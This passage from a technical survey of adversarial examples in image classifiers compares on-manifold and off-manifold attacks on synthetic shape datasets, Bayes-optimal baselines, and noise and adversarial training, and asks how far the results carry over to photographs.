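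Unlike the spheres, handwritten digits have a geometry that would permit errors much farther from the data than those of an ordinary network. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1 percent of MNIST but has an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary convolutional network (one that scans the picture with small filters) had a lower error rate, 0.7 percent, but its errors were only 1.3 away on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also concludes that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

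### Single pixels on centred lines

Kügler and colleagues removed uncertainty about whether the network had seen enough data and whether the attack was strong enough. They made 15 versions of their dataset of black-and-white lines, using five picture sizes from 16 by 16 to 80 by 80 pixels and three step sizes for the angle. They trained five small convolutional networks on each version. All 75 networks correctly classified every picture that the generator could draw.

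They then flipped every pixel of every picture, one at a time, and recorded the network's output. For the version of the dataset with 4,228 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, this produced 17.3 million altered pictures for each network. This exhaustive search can't miss a successful one-pixel attack, whereas PGD can.

Because the lines are symmetric about the centre, any two different pictures in the dataset differ in at least two pixels. Flipping a single pixel therefore always produces an off-manifold picture, meaning one that is not in the dataset.

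All the networks misclassified some altered pictures, but only for lines at angles close to 0 or 40 degrees, where the class changes. The share of pixel flips that caused an error fell as the pictures got larger. The pixels most likely to cause an error lay away from the lines rather than along their edges, where a flip can make the angle ambiguous. For example, if two lines on either side of the class boundary differ in exactly two pixels, flipping one of these produces a picture equally close to both. Kügler and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority of the misclassified pictures were not ambiguous.

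The attacked pictures were thus hard cases, but the perturbations looked like noise. The networks may have made these errors because they add up evidence from separate pixels, though the study did not test this. A pixel far from a line at −1 degree may lie on the line at 20 degrees, which belongs to the other class. Such weak evidence might be enough to change the network's classification of a picture that is already close to the boundary.

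The result covers only one flip per picture. An attacker who could change several pixels might also succeed on lines far from the boundary.

### Letters and curves

Stutz and colleagues compared attacks on pixels with attacks on latent parameters. They trained five small convolutional networks at each training-set size, from 250 to 40,000 FONTS letters. The pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, and the latent attack had the same limit for each of the six transformation parameters.

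For 4,377 letters from successful pixel attacks, the distance to the nearest picture the generator could draw in the same typeface was nearly the same as the size of the perturbation. This means the attacks left the manifold almost at a right angle. Successful latent attacks were much harder to find.

As the training set grew, the test error fell and the latent attack succeeded less often, but the success rate of the pixel attack hardly changed. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are test errors that an attacker has searched for. Training on more letters helps against them because a new letter could be the same image the attack would have produced. It helps little against the pixel attack because an ordinary training set, however large, contains no letters with adversarial noise.

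Kindermans and Staats found an even clearer difference on Squiggles. They trained a ResNet-34, a common 34-layer image network, on 66 million SineNet curves and then attacked it.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.75% |
| Latent parameters, most harmful of nine budgets (ℓ2 of 0.075) | 94.8% |
| Pixels, ℓ2 of 0.15 | 12.86% |

A pixel change of 0.15, spread evenly over the 3,600 pixels, alters each by 0.0025, less than one grey level. It is also too small to erase any part of the curve, because every point on the curve is within 0.71 pixel widths of a pixel whose brightness is at least exp(−0.5), or about 0.6. The labelling rule can't classify the attacked pictures, but it is safe to assume that nearly all of them kept their true label.

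The pixel attack worked about equally well at any distance from the class boundary. The curves it succeeded on had much the same distribution of distances as all curves, so it also fooled the network on large, obvious loops. By contrast, more than half of the network's ordinary mistakes were on curves that almost belonged to the other class. Curves that fooled the network after a latent attack were closer to the boundary than typical curves but further from it than ordinary mistakes, and Kindermans and Staats found many of them ambiguous to the eye.

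The 94.8 percent is an upper limit on the network's accuracy because it is based only on the last image of each attack. But a more thorough search would have to find about 22 times as many errors to match the pixel attack.

When Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels, robustness to latent attacks improved but robustness to pixel attacks declined. Test accuracy rose to 99.59 percent, and the most harmful latent attack reduced it only to 98.62 percent. The sharper pictures make crossings easier to see, but they also give a pixel attacker four times as many pixels to change, while the number of latent parameters stays the same.

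This may also explain why on-manifold attacks worked so well on the spheres. The surface of a sphere in 500 dimensions has 499 dimensions, so keeping the attacker on it removes only one direction of movement. In FONTS, the latent attacker has 6 directions instead of 784, and in Squiggles, it has at most 200 instead of 3,600. The spheres are therefore a poor guide to pictures in which most pixel changes lead off the manifold.

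### On-manifold attacks that succeed more often

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They studied photographs and handwritten digits, whose true manifold is unknown, and approximated it in two ways.

One approximation is to run PGD on the input of a network trained to generate images of a given class. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained classifiers under this attack and under PGD on the pixels.

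| Dataset | No attack | PGD on pixels | PGD through the generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| ImageNet | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |

Xiao and colleagues write that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than off-manifold ones. For ordinarily trained networks, these figures support that claim only on CIFAR-10. The attack budgets are also not comparable, since the off-manifold budget limits the change to the pixels and the on-manifold budget limits the change to the generator's input.

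Even so, the generator attacks did far more damage than the latent attack on Squiggles, which left accuracy at 94.8 percent. Test error does not explain the difference, because the MNIST classifier and the Squiggles network had similar error rates on ordinary images (1.18 and 1.25 percent). The generator may be the reason, since a learned generator can produce images outside the true manifold, and Xiao and colleagues note that their attack can change an image a great deal. They relied on the generator to preserve the class and had no rule to check whether it did, so some of the images counted as errors could be poor drawings or digits of another class. Genuine on-manifold errors may also be more common for digits than for curves.

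The other approximation allows a fairer comparison. For each class of CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues found the directions in which the training images vary most and least. Attacks reduced accuracy to 12 percent when limited to the 500 directions of most variation, to 22 percent when limited to the 500 of least variation, and to 5.27 percent when allowed all 3,072. If attacks succeeded only because training images do not vary in some directions, attacks limited to the directions of least variation should have reduced accuracy more than those limited to the directions of most variation.

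But changing a photograph along directions in which photographs vary a lot does not necessarily produce another photograph. Blending a photograph of a frog with an arbitrary mixture of 500 common patterns will usually give an image unlike any real photograph. This is because the set of real photographs is curved, and a flat 500-dimensional space contains many images outside it.

Xiao and colleagues also proved that on-manifold attacks can greatly increase a classifier's error on Gaussian mixtures, where each class consists of clusters of normally distributed points and the manifold is known exactly. On-manifold errors can therefore occur without a faulty generator. The result does not show how common these errors are in pictures of shapes, where the classes have a different form.

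### When the best possible classifier is known

A network might be vulnerable to adversarial attacks because even the best possible classifier for its task would be. To test this, Richardson and Weiss built image datasets for which they could calculate the best possible classifier (*A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, 2020).

They sorted real pictures into two classes, such as smiling and unsmiling faces, and fitted a statistical model to each class. They then discarded the real pictures and drew new ones from the models. Each model combines many components, and a component produces a picture x as

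x = Az + μ + η

where μ is an average picture, Az is a random mixture of a few typical variations (ten for faces and six for digits), and η is faint pixel noise. The samples are blurry but recognisable. Richardson and Weiss made 12 datasets of faces and three of digits.

The models give a probability density for any grid of pixels, p₁(x) for one class and p₂(x) for the other. The Bayes-optimal classifier chooses the class with the higher density, and no classifier can be more accurate when the classes are equally common. Its accuracy was almost 100 percent. Unlike the rule for Squiggles, it can also label an image after a pixel attack. If we treat its output as the true label, any attack that changes its output also changes the true label, and the smallest such attack has size ε*.

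Richardson and Weiss proved that this distance depends on how the classes are spread out, not on the number of dimensions. Suppose each class is a round cloud with the same small spread, and the centres are a distance D apart. The boundary lies halfway between them, so ε* is about D/2 for nearly every image, whether the images have three pixels or 50,000.

The distance can shrink to almost nothing if the classes have different spreads. For example, suppose a feature averages zero in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.01 in class 1 and 1 in class 2. Values within about 0.03 of zero are more likely to come from class 1, and all others from class 2. If nothing else distinguishes the classes, changing this feature by about 0.03 alters the true label, even though such a change can be invisible.

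The two researchers built a symmetric version of each dataset, in which the pixel noise had the same small spread everywhere, and an asymmetric one. For male and female faces, the average ℓ2 change needed to fool the optimal classifier was 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. By eye, changes below 1.5 were almost undetectable, while changes of around 3 clearly altered the face.

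They then trained other classifiers on the symmetric datasets, where a robust solution exists. These are the results for smiling and unsmiling faces.

| Classifier | Average ℓ2 change needed to fool it |
|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with radial basis functions | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

A support vector machine is an older method that tries to place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the training examples of both. A linear one can produce only a flat boundary, while one with radial basis functions can produce a curved boundary because it compares a new picture with stored training pictures and gives more weight to those nearby.

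The convolutional network was accurate but vulnerable on all 15 datasets. Richardson and Weiss tried more layers, more filters and up to a million training images, but none of these made it noticeably more robust. The radial support vector machine learned a robust classifier from the same images, so the network's weakness on these datasets came from the way it learned and was not an unavoidable result of the number of dimensions or a shortage of data.

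The figures for the trained classifiers are only upper bounds, because a stronger attack might find smaller changes that fool them. Only the optimal classifier's robustness has been proved. Richardson and Weiss also trained classifiers to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, which contain real photographs. The support vector machine was again harder to fool than the network, but its accuracy was on average 7 percent lower, and they do not recommend replacing networks with it.

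### Rival explanations

Kindermans and Staats favour the *off-manifold* explanation, which is that training does not determine how a network responds to changes that the generator cannot produce. A very simple classifier shows how this could happen. Suppose one pixel of a picture is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and 900 background pixels are always black. The classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with 0.5. During training, each weight changes in proportion to its pixel's brightness, so the background weights keep their random starting values.

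Suppose half of the background pixels' weights are 0.1 and half are −0.1. The classifier correctly labels every picture from the generator. But an attacker who brightens the 450 background pixels with positive weights by slightly more than 0.011, about three grey levels, adds 0.5 to the total and changes the answer.

FONTS and Squiggles fit this explanation well. In both, pixel attacks left the manifold and succeeded far more easily than latent attacks. In FONTS, more data did not help against pixel attacks. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the same general point that even a classifier that is optimal on the data can have adversarial examples unless the data fill the whole space of possible inputs.

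This explanation is incomplete, though. On the spheres, the errors were on the manifold. On the centred lines, every flip moved the image off the manifold, but flips caused errors only near the class boundary. The radial support vector machine was trained on the same images as the convolutional network, with the same directions missing, but was much harder to attack successfully. Gaps in the data make errors possible, and the learning method affects whether they occur.

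Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that image datasets contain patterns that people cannot perceive but that predict the class. These patterns help a network classify ordinary images correctly, but an attacker can reverse them with a change too small to see. As evidence, they built a dataset meant to exclude these patterns, and a network trained on it was robust.

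The spheres show that nearby errors can arise without any hidden pattern. Only the distance from the centre predicts the class there, and the simple network failed because it had estimated its coefficients badly. Richardson and Weiss also count their results against the hidden-pattern explanation, since their networks were vulnerable even when the best classifier was robust. But the existence of a robust classifier does not rule out that explanation, because a dataset can contain both a robust pattern and a fragile one that predict the class, and a network may learn the fragile one.

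Kindermans and Staats say their results do not contradict those of Ilyas and colleagues. Squiggles even contains a possible hidden pattern, the invisible shading around each point of the curve. Rounding the images to 256 grey levels leaves much less of this shading. If a network trained on the rounded images were much harder to fool, that would suggest the shading matters.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects small adversarial perturbations to the errors that networks make under large random noise. Suppose the boundary near an image is flat, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel makes the network wrong 1 percent of the time. The boundary must then be 2.33 × 0.08, or about 0.19, from the image. In a picture of 60 by 60 pixels, the noise has a typical length of 4.8, about 26 times as large.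 Random noise rarely points towards the boundary, so it has to be much larger than an attacker's perturbation to cause an error.

The results on centred lines directly support this explanation. Because Kügler and colleagues tried every flip, the share that fooled a network is also its error rate for a random pixel flip. This rate was above zero for every network, although all of them classified the unaltered pictures perfectly. But the explanation only connects two kinds of error and doesn't explain why the network fails on noisy images. The off-manifold explanation is compatible with it and could fill that gap, since the generator doesn't draw noisy images.

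*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) argues that a major cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Suppose 100 unrelated features each overlap by 0.1 with the feature for "this curve crosses itself". Raising each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the signal for a crossing, although the curve has not visibly changed.

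The experiments on the four shape datasets provide only indirect evidence about superposition, because none of them measured overlap between features inside a network. The centred lines have two latent parameters, length and angle, and the networks had a layer of 128 units to represent them. The networks should have had little need for superposition, but a single pixel could still fool them. This is slight evidence against superposition as the only cause of their vulnerability, though a network may form many more features than the generator has parameters.

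## Training that makes attacks act on the shape

The smallest change that fools an ordinarily trained network is often a faint one spread across the whole image, because ordinary training doesn't stop the network from responding to such changes. If further training does, an attacker has to use more of the allowed change on the features that determine the class.

### Why the attacker turns to the shape

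The simple classifier from the previous section gives a weight of 1 to the one pixel that decides the class, and weights of 0.1 or −0.1 to 900 background pixels that are always black. Its answer changes when the weighted total passes 0.5. Suppose the true class also changes when the deciding pixel passes 0.5.

Now add Gaussian noise η, with standard deviation σ, to every training image x. If the loss is the squared difference between the total and a target y, its average over the noise is

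average of (w·(x + η) − y)² = (w·x − y)² + σ²‖w‖²

where w is the list of weights. The last term penalises all weights. The deciding pixel keeps a weight close to 1 because the classifier needs it to reach the target. The background weights contribute nothing to the first term, so training gradually shrinks them towards zero.

An ℓ2 attacker has the largest effect within its budget when it changes each pixel in proportion to its weight. If the picture starts entirely black, pixels can only get brighter, so the attacker brightens the deciding pixel and the 450 background pixels with positive weights.

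| Size of background weights | Smallest ℓ2 change that fools the classifier | Change to the deciding pixel | Change to each background pixel used | Share of the effect from the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 82% |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.012 | 53% |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.005 | 4% |

As the background weights shrink, the attack gets larger and moves onto the deciding pixel. That pixel never reaches 0.5, so the true label stays the same in all three rows. In the middle row, the faint changes to the background still supply more than half of the effect, even though the deciding pixel changes 20 times as much as any other and a picture of the perturbation would show a single bright dot.

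Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, make a similar argument for neural networks, proving that if a network is more robust to changes off the data manifold than to changes along it, its gradients lie approximately on the manifold. An attack that follows these gradients should look like a change to the object. They found this pattern in image networks trained with attacked images, with added noise, or with a direct penalty on large gradients. They also distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness. An excessively robust network presumably ignores some changes along the manifold, which may include changes of class.

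### Noise training on Squiggles

Kindermans and Staats tested training with added noise on 60 by 60 pixel images of SineNet curves. The highest of their three noise levels had a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel, which gives the noise a typical ℓ2 length of 4.8, or 32 times the attack budget of 0.15. They describe adding noise as inflating the data manifold, so that slightly altered pictures also belong to the training data.

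Comparing lengths makes the attack look smaller than it is, because the noise is spread over 3,600 directions and has a standard deviation of only 0.08 in each. About one noisy picture in 33 moves 0.15 or more in the direction an attacker would choose, so this happens often over 66 million training curves.

Noise training raised accuracy under the pixel attack from 12.86 to 92.84 percent, cutting the error rate by 92 percent. Kindermans and Staats conclude that the off-manifold explanation could account for that share of the successful attacks.

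The experiment supports their explanation but also fits another. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues linked adversarial errors to errors in noise, and that link predicts the same improvement. Any training that reduces errors on noisy pictures should also push the boundary further from the original pictures, whether or not the original weakness came from leaving the manifold.

Attacks on the noise-trained network, unlike those on the ordinary network, succeeded mainly near the class boundary, at distances similar to those of its ordinary mistakes. The crossings in these pictures were also harder to see. A few errors were still on curves relatively far from the boundary, and Kindermans and Staats accept that these could be considered truly adversarial.

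Noise training also changed the perturbations. Those for the ordinary network already focused on a meaningful part of the curve, but they also covered much of the picture with a checkerboard of lighter and darker pixels. The generator can't produce this pattern because it draws soft dots on a black background. After noise training, the widespread checkerboard was gone and the perturbations concentrated on a meaningful region.

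Kindermans and Staats used the generator to split the perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, and found that most of its power still came from the off-manifold part. They give no percentage and do not specify whether "power" means the size of each part or its effect on the network's answer.

An attack can be in the right place and still leave the manifold, for example by changing the line's brightness instead of its position. The generator can move a stretch of curve sideways, but it can't make it fainter, because every dot has the same peak brightness. An attack that slightly dims the line at a crossing acts on the feature that decides the class, but produces a picture the generator could not have drawn.

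The number of off-manifold directions also matters. A SineNet picture has at most 200 independent directions along the manifold and at least 3,400 off it. Suppose noise training made the network four times less sensitive in each off-manifold direction than in each on-manifold one. The squared size of the best ℓ2 attack would then be split between on-manifold and off-manifold directions in the ratio 200 to 3,400/16, or 200 to 212.5, so slightly more than half would still be off-manifold. The finding is therefore compatible with Srinivas and Bordt's account if the difference in sensitivity was too small to outweigh the difference in the number of directions.

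### Looking semantic and changing the class

Researchers can judge whether a perturbation is semantic by where it changes the picture, but they need the true label of the attacked picture to tell whether the perturbation is class-flipping.

If an attacker raises the three gap pixels in the square outline to 0.2, the outline is still open, so a network that changes its answer to "closed" is wrong. "Closed" becomes the right answer if the attacker raises them to 0.5, the rule's threshold. Researchers commonly rescale perturbations for printing (Stutz and colleagues, for example, print normalised differences), but at full contrast these two look identical. Rescaled pictures therefore show where an attack changed the image, but not whether it went far enough to change the class.

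For Squiggles, the evidence on noise training concerns where attacks change the image. A pixel change of 0.15 can't erase a line, so if an attack of that size makes the network miss an obvious loop, the network has made a sensitivity error, even if the change is centred on the crossing. This is less clear for curves that almost touch themselves, because a small change could make them ambiguous to a person.

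Two further experiments, which Kindermans and Staats do not report, could show whether these perturbations lead towards the other class. One is to convert the on-manifold part of each perturbation into a change in the latent parameters, redraw the curve and recompute its label. The other is to enlarge the whole perturbation step by step and ask people at each step whether the curve crosses itself.

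They also report latent attacks only on networks trained without noise, so it is unknown whether the noise-trained network misses more real class changes, as the robust networks did in Tramèr and colleagues' study of handwritten digits.

### Adversarial training on FONTS

Noise training spreads its effort over all directions, whereas adversarial training concentrates on those in which the current network is weakest. Stutz and colleagues compared two versions on the FONTS letters. The ordinary version looks for the most harmful change to the pixels and adjusts the weights w to reduce the resulting loss:

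minimise over w: the sum over training letters of max L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

Each training batch was half attacked letters and half unaltered ones. Unlike the attacks used for testing, the training attacks always ran for the full 40 steps, even if the network's prediction changed earlier.

The on-manifold version instead changes the six transformation parameters and redraws the letter:

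minimise over w: the sum over training letters of max L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3

Here dec(z + ζ) is the picture drawn from the altered parameters. A change of 0.3 in the generator's units allows a rotation of about 17 degrees. The letter and typeface stay fixed, so this training keeps finding positions and slants of the same letter that the network handles badly.

On-manifold training reduced test error considerably, especially with few training letters. Success rates of latent attacks fell along with test error, but the networks gained little protection against pixel attacks.

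Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, made the networks more resistant to pixel attacks, and unlike in the other schemes, their resistance improved as the training set grew. But it gave a higher test error than normal training on the same number of letters. A 13-layer network needed 1.5 to 2 times as many letters to reach the same test error. Because latent attacks generally succeed more often when test error is higher, this training probably offers no special protection against them. Combining the two versions gave lower test error but less resistance to pixel attacks than ordinary adversarial training alone.

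Stutz and colleagues attribute the higher test error to the model having to learn noise patterns as well as letters. They therefore reject the claim that accuracy and robustness must conflict, and point out that a well-known theoretical argument for that claim allows the attacker to change the true label.

But their own pixel budget may have the same flaw. In Tramèr and colleagues' work, changes of the same size gave some handwritten digits a new label. FONTS contains pairs such as C and G that differ by a short stroke, and nobody has measured the class-changing distance ε* between them. If some training attacks turned one letter into another, the network learned wrong labels, which could explain part of the rise in test error.

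The FONTS study measures robustness but does not examine whether pixel attacks look more like changes to the letters after adversarial training. Measuring the share of the perturbations that falls on the strokes that distinguish each pair of letters, before and after training, would test this.

### Readable attacks on photographs

*On the human-recognizability phenomenon of adversarially trained deep image classifiers* (2021) makes that visual comparison with photographs. It shows attacks on two 18-layer networks with the same design, one trained normally on CIFAR-10 and the other on PGD attacks. As the attack on the PGD-trained network grows, the picture gradually becomes recognisable as the target class, whereas the attack on the normally trained one only makes the original object look noisy. Other training methods that produced less robustness also produced less recognisable perturbations.

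However, readable perturbations do not prove that a network is robust. *Adversarially Robust Segmentation Models Learn Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (Sandoval-Segura, 2022) describes earlier work in which training on weak attacks gave networks readable gradients but little or no robustness. A network can evidently learn to respond to recognisable features and still be sensitive to faint noise, as in the middle row of the table for the simple classifier.

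In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest ℓ2 change to each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images that altered the network's answer. They then repeated the search 49 times for each image, each time requiring the new change to be at right angles to all previous ones. This gave 50 directions for each image in which the network could be fooled.

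With changes of up to 0.5 in the first direction, an ordinary ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, had an estimated accuracy of zero. A robust ResNet-50, trained on attacks with a budget of 0.5, had an estimated accuracy of 65.4 percent, which fell to 36.3 percent with changes of up to 1.0. An attacker therefore usually needed a larger change to fool the robust network, and a larger change gives visible features more room to appear.

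Some ships that the robust network classified as cars had acquired parts that looked like wheels. Paiton and colleagues say that one of them, with an ℓ2 change of 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance. But a horse with a larger change of 1.2 was still clearly a horse. A change of 1.12 spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image is only about five grey levels per value. The usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits ℓ2 changes of up to 1.74, so neither change is unusually large.

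The wheels suggest that the attack was semantic, but they do not show that the ship had become a car. Paiton and colleagues relied on their own inspection for the description and did not collect labels from independent raters. Without a labelling rule, nobody can determine whether wheels alone are enough to cross the true boundary between ship and car, or calculate how much further the image would have to change.

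Another result from the same study suggests that robust networks do not always follow human categories. After adversarial training, the ResNet-50's 50 directions usually led to a wider variety of wrong classes, and Paiton and colleagues conclude that these classes were less closely related to the original object. The effect was weaker in a larger network, where variety increased for only six of the ten classes. A perturbation can thus add recognisable parts even when it leads to a class that a person would not consider similar to the original.

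Human labels provide better evidence that some readable attacks change the class. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study of CIFAR-10, attacks on an adversarially trained network appeared to add features of birds, deer or dogs to the original photographs, and raters often chose the same wrong class as the network. Even a weaker attack, of the kind used in training, made one photograph look like a dog, a horse or a mixture of both.

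Readable gradients can also have a cause unrelated to the true class. Saliency maps show how strongly each pixel affects a network's output, and after adversarial training they often highlight only a few pixels. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) attribute this sparsity to the norm that limits the training attacks.

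An attacker with a small ℓ∞ budget ε changes every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This raises the loss by about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + …), where gᵢ is the gradient at pixel i. Training against such attacks therefore pushes the model toward gradients with a small sum of absolute values. For example, the gradients (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have an ℓ2 length of 1, but their sums are 1 and 2, so training pushes the model toward the first, which depends on a single pixel. An ℓ2 attack would raise the loss equally in both cases.

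Lunk and colleagues proved a version of this result for a close variant of adversarial training, using networks with one hidden layer in the limit of unlimited data and width and a vanishing budget. In their experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger ℓ∞ training budgets also gave sparser gradients. In a separate experiment, ℓ2 training did not increase their main scale-independent measure of sparsity. The effect therefore probably does not explain the focused perturbations on Squiggles, where training used Gaussian noise and the attack had an ℓ2 budget.

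A sparse map can still highlight the wrong pixels. If a dataset accidentally marked one class with a bright dot in the corner, a network that relied only on the dot would have the sparsest possible map. In a shape dataset, a researcher can detect this shortcut by comparing the highlighted pixels with those used by the labelling rule. Photographs have no rule that specifies the relevant pixels, so a map that neatly follows a ship's outline may look convincing without showing that the network used the outline to classify the image.

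## How far results on shapes carry over to other images

Photographs have more pixels than the pictures in most shape datasets, and they contain texture and background. Their classes rarely depend on a single feature, and researchers can't generate an unlimited number of correctly labelled photographs. Each of these differences could stop a result on shapes from holding for photographs.

### Training data

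Kindermans and Staats trained their main network on 66 million SineNet curves, about 55 times the number of images in ImageNet's training set. They also trained it on smaller sets for the same number of steps, repeating the curves as needed.

| Training curves | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 32,758 | 89.35% | 10.65% |
| About 2 million | 97.95% | 2.05% |
| 66 million | 98.75% | 1.25% |

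The task looks easy to a person, but the network made 1.6 times as many mistakes when trained on 2 million curves as when trained on 66 million. Even the smaller set has more curves than ImageNet has photographs.

The paper reports no attacks on the networks trained on smaller sets. On the FONTS letters, latent attacks succeeded more often when test error was higher, so a network trained on 32,758 curves would probably do worse under a latent attack than the main network. The finding that on-manifold errors are rare may therefore depend on training with far more data than most photograph classifiers get.

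This objection is weaker against the finding about pixel attacks. Faint changes to the pixels made the main network misclassify 87 percent of curves even after it had trained on 66 million examples, so a shortage of data can't be the whole cause. Kindermans and Staats predict that networks trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet, a dataset of photographs, would still have adversarial examples, although noise training would protect them somewhat better.

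A result on CIFAR-10 fits the main part of that prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, mostly images generated by another network, and used adversarial training instead of noise. It classified 93.68 percent of ordinary test images correctly, but only 73.71 percent under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255. That was the best published result at the time, in 2024.

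### Resolution

Kindermans and Staats also tested noise training on their larger pictures, of 120 by 120 pixels. To compare the results with those at 60 by 60, we have to decide which attack budgets are equivalent. If an attacker changes each of n pixels by the same amount δ, the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation is

√(δ² + δ² + … + δ²) = δ√n

Doubling an image's height and width quadruples the number of pixels n and doubles √n, so the same change per pixel needs twice the ℓ2 budget.

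| Picture size | ℓ2 budget | Change per pixel, if spread evenly | Accuracy of the noise-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 60 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 92.84% |
| 120 × 120 | 0.15 | 0.00125 | 96.50% |
| 120 × 120 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 88.52% |

The larger images are more vulnerable when the change per pixel is kept the same, and Kindermans and Staats conclude that robustness declined slightly. The larger images seem safer when the budget is instead held at 0.15.

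That conclusion depends on the kind of change. The renderer gives the line a fixed width in pixels, so a given stretch of curve is twice as long in the larger picture but no thicker. It therefore covers twice as many pixels rather than four times as many, and dimming it by the same amount takes only √2 times the ℓ2 budget, or 0.21. Accuracy at 0.21 is presumably between 88.52 and 96.50 percent, which could be above or below the 92.84 percent for the smaller pictures. The experiment therefore does not show whether robustness to attacks on the line itself rose or fell.

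The rarity of large random changes is a stronger reason to doubt that noise training scales. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 per pixel shifts one picture in 33 by 0.15 or more in an attacker's chosen direction, but only about one in 11,000 by 0.30 or more. A network trained on the larger pictures therefore gets far fewer examples of the changes it has to resist.

The problem grows with image size. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, so a change of 0.0025 per value has an ℓ2 norm of 0.97. This is 12 standard deviations of the same noise, which training would never produce by chance. To reach that distance as often as it does in the small Squiggles pictures, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.52, half the range from black to white. Kindermans and Staats also do not expect the defence to scale indefinitely.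 They argue that the volume around the data manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so training may need ever more data to cover it.

### Noise training on photographs

Results on photographs support this doubt. Ford and colleagues, who linked adversarial errors to errors in noise, trained networks on noisy versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and then attacked them with PGD. They describe the gain in robustness as moderate and smaller than that from adversarial training. On the 60 by 60 Squiggles images, noise training prevented 92 percent of the errors caused by the pixel attack. The studies used different attack budgets, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but Kindermans and Staats also say the defence worked much better on their Squiggles images.

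The accuracy of the photograph networks on noisy images suggests why.

| Dataset | Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy on noisy training images | Accuracy on noisy test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.075 | 100% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.15 | 99.9% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 62.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 89.0% | 73.9% |
| ImageNet | 0.4 | 78.3% | 65.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.8 | 65.2% | 54.0% |

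The CIFAR-10 networks learned to classify almost all their training images through the noise but failed on many new ones. The Squiggles network never trained on the same curve twice, so memorising examples couldn't help it. Training on more photographs would probably narrow the gap on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, however, accuracy also falls on the training images as the noise increases, and more photographs would not fix that. Either the network is too small for the task or the noise hides details that distinguish the classes.

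Ford and colleagues also calculated how accurate a network must be in noise to resist small attacks. On ImageNet, they found almost no visible difference between photographs and altered versions less than 5 away in the ℓ2 norm. If the boundary between classes is roughly flat, a network can resist all such changes only if its error rate at a noise level of 0.6 is below 10⁻¹⁵. The network they trained at that noise level had an error rate of 40.3 percent.

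### Content

Ford and colleagues found that noise training also made their CIFAR-10 networks less accurate on photographs with reduced contrast or simulated fog. At the most severe contrast reduction, the ordinary network was 85.66 percent accurate, compared with 19.36 percent for a network trained with noise of up to 0.1. In the thickest fog, the figures were 76.58 and 38.01 percent. This weakness could not have shown up on Squiggles, which has no low-contrast images because every picture has a bright line on a black background.

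Simple pictures can also make a defence look better than it is. Most pixels in MNIST are close to black or white, so a network that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 cancels any change of up to 0.3 to those pixels. Ford and colleagues cite evidence that a well-known adversarially trained MNIST network had learned to do roughly this. It resisted small attacks, but in Gaussian noise of 0.3 its accuracy was 78.2 percent, compared with 96.9 percent for an ordinary network. Rounding would destroy much of the information in a photograph, where intermediate shades matter.

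A noise-trained Squiggles network might also resist attacks by ignoring faint changes to the black background. A designer could test this by drawing the same curves on grey or textured backgrounds and retraining the network. The labels would stay the same because they depend only on the curves' coordinates. If the retrained network resisted attacks as well as before, the plain background would not explain its resistance.

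The designer's choice of classes is harder to correct for. One crossing decides the class of a curve, so an attacker can change all the evidence for that class by altering a few pixels. A photograph of a dog usually shows ears, legs and fur, and the dog is still recognizable if one of these is hidden. Class-changing distances measured on curves are therefore weak evidence about the distances for photographs. Kindermans and Staats add that ImageNet pictures with several valid labels can lead to a worse classifier, a problem that curves do not have.

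The best reply to these objections is that the simplicity of the images lets a program check the true label after an attack. Researchers can add realism in stages while keeping as much of that check as possible. Two projects have built datasets of intermediate realism, one from redrawn photographs and the other from simulated streets.

### Redrawn photographs

Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020), in *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, built On-Manifold ImageNet (OM-ImageNet) as follows.

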